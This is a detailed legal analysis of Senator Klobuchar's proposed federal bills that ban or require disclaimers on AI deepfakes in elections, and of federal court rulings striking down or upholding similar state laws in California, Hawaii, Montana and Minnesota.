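Probably few people missed that the video was a parody. Kohls argued that this was obvious with or without a label, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. Indicator's *Faked Up 11*, a newsletter on digital deception, agreed that hardly anyone whom a warning label might help would have believed the video. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC News that most people wouldn't believe the voice was Harris's, but that it still made the video more powerful.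 If he is right, a label would leave much of the video's effect intact, because that effect doesn't depend on fooling anyone.

The disclaimer bill also probably wouldn't have applied to Musk's post. Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the committee's substitute, which requires a notice only when someone spends money to finance the communication. Musk just shared the video on his own platform. Her two tiers therefore don't cover her own example, an unpaid parody that loses its caption as it spreads. Covering it would require labels on ordinary people's unpaid posts, which would make the bill harder to defend.

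Klobuchar's assurance that the video was a parody wouldn't have bound a court. Under the ban bill, Harris could have sued Kohls or Musk and asked for an immediate injunction. A judge would have had to decide whether the clip was a parody, perhaps within days and before a full trial. The bill doesn't specify who must prove that the parody exception applies, or whether a clip that is plainly a joke with its original caption is still a parody when someone reposts it without one.

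Politicians disagreed about this clip. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a fellow Democrat, was upset by it and signed a law against deceptive election media, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Kohls challenged California's restrictions in court. A satirist can't be very confident in an exemption when two prominent supporters of regulation treat the same video so differently.

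### Disclaimers and *Citizens United*

Klobuchar is more confident about the disclaimer bill. She told the Senate that it stands "on solid Constitutional ground" because the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure laws.

*Citizens United* is the most useful of those rulings for her. A conservative non-profit of that name wanted to run television ads for its film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was running for president in 2008. Federal law required the ads to name who was responsible for them and the group to report its spending. Eight of the nine justices upheld these rules. Justice Kennedy reasoned that disclosure doesn't stop anyone from speaking, and that it helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages."

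At the hearing Potter extended this reasoning to deepfakes. He argued that if voters are entitled to know who paid for an ad, they have an especially urgent need to know that the person who seems to be speaking is fake. This argument works well for a cloned voice, which misleads people about who is speaking. But the disclaimer bill also covers an AI-generated sunrise, where the argument is weak because the image doesn't mislead voters about the speaker's identity.

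McConnell told the Rules Committee in May 2024 that political disclaimers had only ever served to show voters who was paying for or endorsing an ad, never to regulate content. A new kind of disclaimer isn't unconstitutional just because it is new, but courts may not apply the looser test they use for ordinary campaign disclosure to Klobuchar's requirement. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post government-written notices, one of which it treated as a content-based regulation of speech.

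Even the looser test has become harder to pass. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the state. It held that a disclosure law must be narrowly tailored to the government's interest, though it need not be the least restrictive option. Klobuchar is right that the Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure laws, but it has also struck some down.

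Fischer made a different argument from McConnell when she blocked the disclaimer bill. She said it echoed two failed proposals, the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, which had placed new burdens on free speech. Klobuchar and the late Republican senator John McCain had promoted the Honest Ads Act, which would have extended the disclosure rules for political ads on television, radio and in print to online ads, Ashley Gold reported for Axios. The DISCLOSE Act would make more political groups reveal their donors.

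Fischer compares the disclaimer bill to two earlier bills that failed in Congress, but a bill's failure there is not evidence that it violates the Constitution. The comparison could even help Klobuchar, because both earlier bills were mainly about disclosing who pays for political speech, the kind of disclosure that *Citizens United* upheld. The more the disclaimer bill resembles them, the weaker McConnell's claim that it does something new. Still, McConnell has the better reading, because the bill's main novelty is a notice about how an ad was made.

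The practical objections may be more serious. Chilson told the hearing that cameras, editing programs and speech recognition tools all use AI, so a broad rule could put a notice on every campaign ad. The notices would take up time candidates had paid for, which would hurt small campaigns most. Cohn warned that "if everything has a disclosure, nothing has a disclosure". Voters might then distrust honest ads as much as deceptive ones. That would add to what researchers call the liar's dividend, the benefit dishonest people gain when the public starts to doubt genuine evidence.

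Klobuchar called the question of which ads should carry a notice the most "eye opening" part of the hearing, and she told the Senate that the bill exempted minor edits in response to the hearing. The exemption addresses Chilson's point about cameras and editing software, but the rule still covers harmless generated images.

A narrower federal disclaimer rule, limited to fabricated speech or conduct, would follow the reasoning of *Citizens United* more closely and produce fewer meaningless labels. Google announced in 2023 that it would require a disclaimer on election ads that use AI to alter people or events, and Potter proposed a notice for content that AI had "materially altered or falsified". A narrower rule would still apply to satire, which Klobuchar sees as an advantage. She said at the committee's vote in May 2024 that the bill would at least tell voters when AI had generated a satirical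 ad, according to her office's *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI*. But a notice that stays on screen throughout a short video may spoil the joke.

### The Sydney Sweeney video

In the summer of 2025, someone used footage of Klobuchar at a Senate hearing on data privacy to make a deepfake of her giving a vulgar speech about a jeans advertisement featuring the actress Sydney Sweeney. She seemed to call Democrats ugly and demand that they appear in such ads too. The clip drew more than a million views on X.

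In *What I didn't say about Sydney Sweeney*, Klobuchar (2025) wrote that she wanted platforms to remove the video or at least label it as "digitally altered content". TikTok removed it and Meta labelled it. X did neither and suggested that she seek a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate. Klobuchar called on Congress to require labels on content "substantially generated by A.I.", without limiting this to political ads.

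She also promoted the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness and make platforms remove unauthorised ones, with exceptions for parody and news. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a revised version by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although several senators still had concerns about free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Like the election bills, it will lapse with the current Congress unless it passes first.

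Critics replied that the Sweeney clip was satire protected by the First Amendment. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, contrasted Klobuchar with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had faced a similar fake about the same advertisement. When the newscaster Chris Cuomo mistook that fake for a real video, Ocasio-Cortez responded by mocking him. Techdirt rightly offered her response as a model of counterspeech, but the episode also shows that a crude fake can fool a professional journalist. The Cato Institute argued that Klobuchar's use of the clip to promote NO FAKES showed how little protection she wanted for satire, regardless of the bill's exceptions.

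Cato's criticism goes too far in one respect. Klobuchar would have accepted a label, and a private platform can label or remove a video without violating the First Amendment, which restricts the government. But the episode weakens her assurances about parody. She readily called the Harris video a parody and asked only for a disclaimer, but when the joke was about her, she wanted the clip taken down if possible and never described it as satire. The ban bill probably wouldn't have applied to the clip, which had no clear link to a federal election, but it would let candidates in the same position decide whether to sue.

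Her op-ed also gives a reason not to rely on labels. She wrote that studies have found people form lasting negative views of someone in a deepfake even when they know it is fake, though she named no study. If that is true, labels can't undo much of the damage, which would explain why she called disclaimers "the bare minimum" in 2023. It would also make the ban harder to justify as a measure against deception, because satire that fools nobody could do the same harm.

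Klobuchar does not appear to have responded publicly to the court rulings against similar state laws. In her statement on the revised NO FAKES Act, which she and her cosponsors introduced in May 2026, she called for laws "as sophisticated as this quickly advancing technology" and did not mention the rulings (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

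## How federal courts have treated similar state laws

In July 2024, Klobuchar told the Senate that 18 states had laws on AI in elections. More have passed them since, including Montana in 2025. Federal judges have ruled in challenges to four of these laws. California, Hawaii and Montana lost on First Amendment grounds. Minnesota's law remains in force, but no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional.

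The three states that lost are all in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that covers most of the West. Its precedents strictly limit laws that compel speech and readily allow people to challenge a law before anyone enforces it against them. Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit. Trial judges issued the rulings against the three states, and their decisions don't bind other courts, so a judge elsewhere could disagree.

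### California

Governor Newsom signed AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody, sued the same day. The law prohibited knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" election content with malice. It covered fakes of a candidate that were reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of officials, ballots and voting machines that were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

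Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law two weeks later. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) describes most of it as "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The order's use of *Sullivan* is weak. Mendez wrote that *Sullivan* protects even deliberate lies about the government, which is right about criticism of the government as an institution. But *Sullivan* lets an individual official recover damages for a knowing lie, and a deepfake of a candidate is much closer to a lie about an individual official.

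Mendez's final judgment in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, is more thorough and relies on *Alvarez* instead. Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated in three ways. It was content-based because it covered only certain election topics and distinguished true depictions from false ones. It was viewpoint-based because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It also favoured some speakers, since candidates could post labelled deepfakes of themselves, and broadcasters and websites were exempt from damages. California agreed that strict scrutiny was the right test for a content-based law of this kind.

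California compared its law to the rules against defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that the law required only likely harm, and that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie. The state also argued that lies meant to manipulate voters are harmful in themselves, which resembles Potter's defence of the ban bill. Mendez held that under *Alvarez*, an intent to deceive isn't enough to remove First Amendment protection.

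Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes, a point that critics of such laws dispute. He cited the New Hampshire robocall and expert evidence that fakes can confuse voters or keep them at home. The judges in Hawaii and Montana also found a compelling interest. The argument that deepfakes haven't done enough damage to justify any law has so far failed, but all three states lost because their laws were not narrowly tailored.

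Mendez listed several less restrictive options. California could punish only lies about when, where and how to vote, or false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered real harm. It could also fund public education or rely on fact-checking and on existing privacy, copyright and defamation law. The state's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for the government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert answered that Community Notes and Grok, the AI chatbot on X, were already helping to flag false claims at scale. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs because the state had the burden of showing that the alternatives would fail.

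His reasoning is less convincing for a fake that appears the night before a vote. In 2024 he quoted Brandeis's condition, "if there be time", but he did not separately consider in either ruling what should happen when there is not enough time.

#### The label for satire

AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a notice saying it had been manipulated. In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest other text, which meant it would have filled the frame of Kohls's video.

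California asked for the looser test that courts use for campaign disclosure. Mendez refused, reasoning that satire is creative work and that the government may not dictate its wording. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state then offered to drop the rule on the disclaimer's size, but he said that requiring disclaimers only on satire would leave serious attempts to deceive without them.

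In 2024 he had been more open to required labels, writing that narrower ones might be constitutional. He left one requirement in force, that audio recordings include a spoken notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes in between. By 2025 he had concluded that this requirement was invalid too, because it applied only to candidates who made deepfakes of themselves.

The state also struggled to say whether its law covered Kohls's Harris video. It first argued that a voter could have mistaken the video for a real ad. It later argued that the law didn't cover satire, but at the final hearing its lawyer wouldn't take a position on the video. Mendez treated this as evidence that AB 2839 was unconstitutionally vague. If the state's own lawyer couldn't classify the video that had prompted the law, an ordinary satirist had little chance of doing so.

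The final order protects only the three plaintiffs from California's enforcement of the law. They are Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour.

#### The law on platforms

California had also passed AB 2655, which required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez ruled against it separately in August 2025. He relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, and not on the First Amendment. The ruling therefore has little bearing on whether Klobuchar's bills are constitutional. But Section 230 also limits federal civil lawsuits, so it would probably protect X or YouTube from most claims under the ban bill unless Congress made an exception.

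### Hawaii

Hawaii's Act 191 was broader than AB 2839 in several ways. It applied from February of each election year until the general election, and it prohibited distributing deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour. The act exempted media with a prescribed disclaimer but had no separate exemption for satire.

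The Babylon Bee challenged the law with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels", and one of Trump endorsing him. Hawaii argued that the law didn't apply to the plaintiffs because no reasonable viewer would believe satire. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii disagreed in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She noted that people had mistaken Babylon Bee articles for real news and that fact-checkers had examined them.

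Park applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech based on its content and exempted some speakers. Unlike AB 2839, it covered fakes that help a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one, so she didn't find it viewpoint-based on its face. But she expected it to discriminate by viewpoint in practice, since no candidate would sue over a fake that helped them.

Hawaii's own evidence weakened its argument that Act 191 was narrowly tailored. The state's expert agreed that better media literacy and political knowledge help people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching those skills would cost more than a ban. Park responded by quoting *NIFLA*, that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". Hawaii had also said that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation. This made Park doubt that the state needed a new law, and the state offered no evidence that its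 existing laws were inadequate.

Faced with competing expert evidence, Park found only that counterspeech "appears to be" a workable alternative, so a state with better data on how far corrections reach might do better in another case.

She also found the law overbroad. It covered anything made with "digital technology", which the law didn't define and which could include any edit to a photograph. The state's lawyer conceded that it applied even to a direct message that only one person saw. The law was also vague, because speakers had to guess how much risk to a candidate was too much, and officials could judge that according to their own politics.

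Park held that the disclaimer provision did not make the law constitutional, because requiring people to add the state's words to their own changes the content of their speech. She quoted Mendez's remark about killing the joke. Her order bars the state defendants from enforcing Act 191 against anyone, not just the plaintiffs. She issued it on 30 January 2026, three days before the law's next election season was due to begin.

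### Montana

Montana's 2025 law is closer to the disclaimer bill. It requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Violators can face civil penalties and criminal prosecution, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, a non-profit law firm that represents Kohls and the plaintiffs in that case.

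Accountability in State Government is a political committee whose treasurer, Dan Bartel, is a former Republican legislator. It sent voters mailers with altered photographs of candidates, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, sent the committee letters saying he was investigating. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a lawyer's summary of the case, dates the first letter to 29 April 2026.

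Gallus reversed his position in August, just before a court hearing, and said the complaints should not proceed. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* presents this as an attempt to avoid a ruling. By then, the committee had been under investigation for almost four months, and the primary was long over. Beam had raised the same concern in *281 Care*.

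On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction, holding that Montana's law was probably content-based and viewpoint-based and that the state had not tailored it narrowly enough. A disclaimer rule that covers only negative ads is easy to challenge as viewpoint-based. If one campaign uses AI to add a cheering crowd behind its candidate and a rival uses AI to add an embarrassing flag behind the same candidate, only the rival needs a disclaimer. The state may think attacks do more damage, but the rule still burdens criticism of politicians without burdening praise.

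Watters limited the injunction to the plaintiffs, citing *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people who aren't part of a lawsuit. Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the injunction allowed Bartel and the committee to run ads they had planned for the general election.

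### Minnesota

Klobuchar has cited the law in her own state, Minnesota, as an example for Congress. The law makes it a crime to distribute a deepfake without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The distributor must know the clip is a deepfake or recklessly disregard whether it is. Most offenders face up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. Since 2024, a convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or office.

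Kohls also challenged this law, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In her *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held that Kohls lacked standing because the law didn't apply to him. The law covers only fakes "so realistic" that a reasonable person would believe them. Kohls had put "PARODY" in his titles and disclosed that he had altered the sound or images, so in her view no reasonable person would be fooled.

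Franson had shared Elon Musk's post of the same video without either notice. Provinzino found that Franson had standing because the law arguably covered that post. She noted that people both sides considered reasonable, including Klobuchar, had treated Musk's post as realistic. Klobuchar's complaint about the video therefore helped show that Minnesota's ban might cover it, although she had told the Senate that her own ban would not.

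Franson still lost, because she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for. The Eighth Circuit upheld both conclusions on 9 February 2026, and neither court ruled on the First Amendment question. According to the excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), Franson's lawyers said at the hearing that they wanted guidance on the constitutional claims. Chief Judge Steven Colloton replied that the court doesn't "dispense guidance" on matters it doesn't need to decide.

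Kohls's lawyers asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. In their petition (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026), they objected that the law has no exception for an accompanying label and that the word "parody" appears in the video's title, not in the video. The objection is serious because a title is easily lost when people share a clip, as Franson's case shows. The court refused the request, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page the firm has since updated.

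That page also says that one of Minnesota's experts, Jeff Hancock, used ChatGPT to help draft a declaration that counterspeech can't defeat deepfakes. Provinzino excluded the declaration, which cited an article that didn't exist. This didn't affect her ruling, which was based on standing and delay, but the state will need other evidence on counterspeech if the case goes further.

X Corp., the company behind X, sued over the same law in 2025. That December the district court held that X Corp. lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim, but it did not decide the First Amendment question. The Kohls case is on hold because it may be coordinated with X Corp.'s.

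The courts' treatment of the Harris video depended partly on the states' arguments. California didn't dispute Kohls's standing and at first said viewers might believe the video. Minnesota said they wouldn't, which prevented Kohls from challenging its law. Because the ban bill expressly exempts parody, a satirist whose work is clearly exempt may also be unable to challenge it in advance. A campaign that planned to use a realistic fake that wasn't parody would have a better chance of bringing such a challenge.

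### Comparing the ban bill with the state laws

No court has ruled on either of Klobuchar's bills, so any conclusion about them is an inference from these cases. The table compares the ban bill with the three state laws closest to it. Montana's disclosure rule is more relevant to the disclaimer bill.

| | S. 1213 (the ban bill) | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Minnesota § 609.771 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
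| **Who may sue** | Candidates whom the fake depicts or concerns | Candidates, officials and anyone who received the content | State agencies, people depicted, candidates likely to suffer harm, voter groups | Prosecutors, people depicted, injured candidates |
| **State of mind** | Knowing distribution; for candidate media outside ads, also a purpose of influencing an election or raising funds | Knowing distribution with malice | Recklessness | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence an election |
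| **Time window** | None | 120 days before an election; for some content, also 60 days after | February of an election year to the general election | 90 days before an election or nominating convention, and during absentee voting |
| **Proof of harm** | None | Harm reasonably likely | Risk of harm | None for a conviction |
| **Satire** | Exempt without a label | Exempt only with a label | No exemption without a label | No written exemption; courts treat labelled parody as outside the law |

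The ban bill avoids some of the defects the judges found. It lets only candidates sue, whereas Mendez complained that AB 2839 let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar". It doesn't require satirists to label their work. It covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, so it isn't viewpoint-based on its face, though Park's point about who would actually sue still fully applies. Its definition is limited to AI, which avoids the problem with Hawaii's term "digital technology" but opens it to the objection that equally deceptive manual edits remain legal.

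The bill shares the more basic defects. It is content-based, its news exceptions favour some speakers, and its second route could cover a private message like the one Hawaii's lawyer conceded that state's law would cover. It also requires no proof of harm, so speakers don't have to guess about effects on "electoral prospects", a problem that troubled Mendez and Park, but this takes the bill even further from defamation. Mendez suggested limiting lawsuits to candidates who had actually suffered harm. The bill limits them to candidates but doesn't require harm.

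The ban bill is broader than the laws that failed in two respects. It has no time window, while all three state laws in the table do. It also doesn't clearly require the distributor to know that a clip is fake, while California's AB 2839 required malice. Adding both limits would help, but AB 2839 had both and still failed. The rulings suggest that a ban would also need to target a specific harm, such as lies about how to vote, and that Congress would need evidence that milder measures don't work.

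### What the label rulings mean for the disclaimer bill

The disclaimer bill applies to any covered ad with substantial AI content, whoever pays for it and whichever candidate it favours. It doesn't single out satire, as AB 2839 did, or negative ads, as Montana's law does, and those two features most weakened the state label requirements in court.

The disclaimer bill's limit to paid communications also helps. Mendez refused to apply the campaign disclosure test partly because he saw satire as creative expression, unlike the speech that campaign finance rules cover. An ordinary paid election ad is much closer to the ads in *Citizens United*, so Klobuchar's lawyers would have a stronger claim to that looser disclosure test than California did. This argument has limits. In the Montana case, a political committee sent the mailers during a campaign, and Watters still applied strict scrutiny.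 However, she was reviewing a viewpoint-based rule, which the disclaimer bill is not.

The format rules are less burdensome than California's. A written notice does not have to be as large as the ad's largest text, and the four-second spoken notice is less demanding than the repeated audio notices that Mendez considered reasonable in 2024.

Satire is the bill's weakest point. If The Babylon Bee paid to promote a fake campaign video about a Senate candidate, the bill would require the notice to stay on screen throughout, and the reasoning of Mendez and Park would apply almost directly. Both judges also relied on a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling in another case brought by X, which held that even a pure transparency rule must pass strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. A court that applied this rule to paid political ads would probably strike down a notice requirement that covers harmless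 AI images as well as deceptive ones. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow that ruling, so the outcome might depend on where someone challenged the bill.
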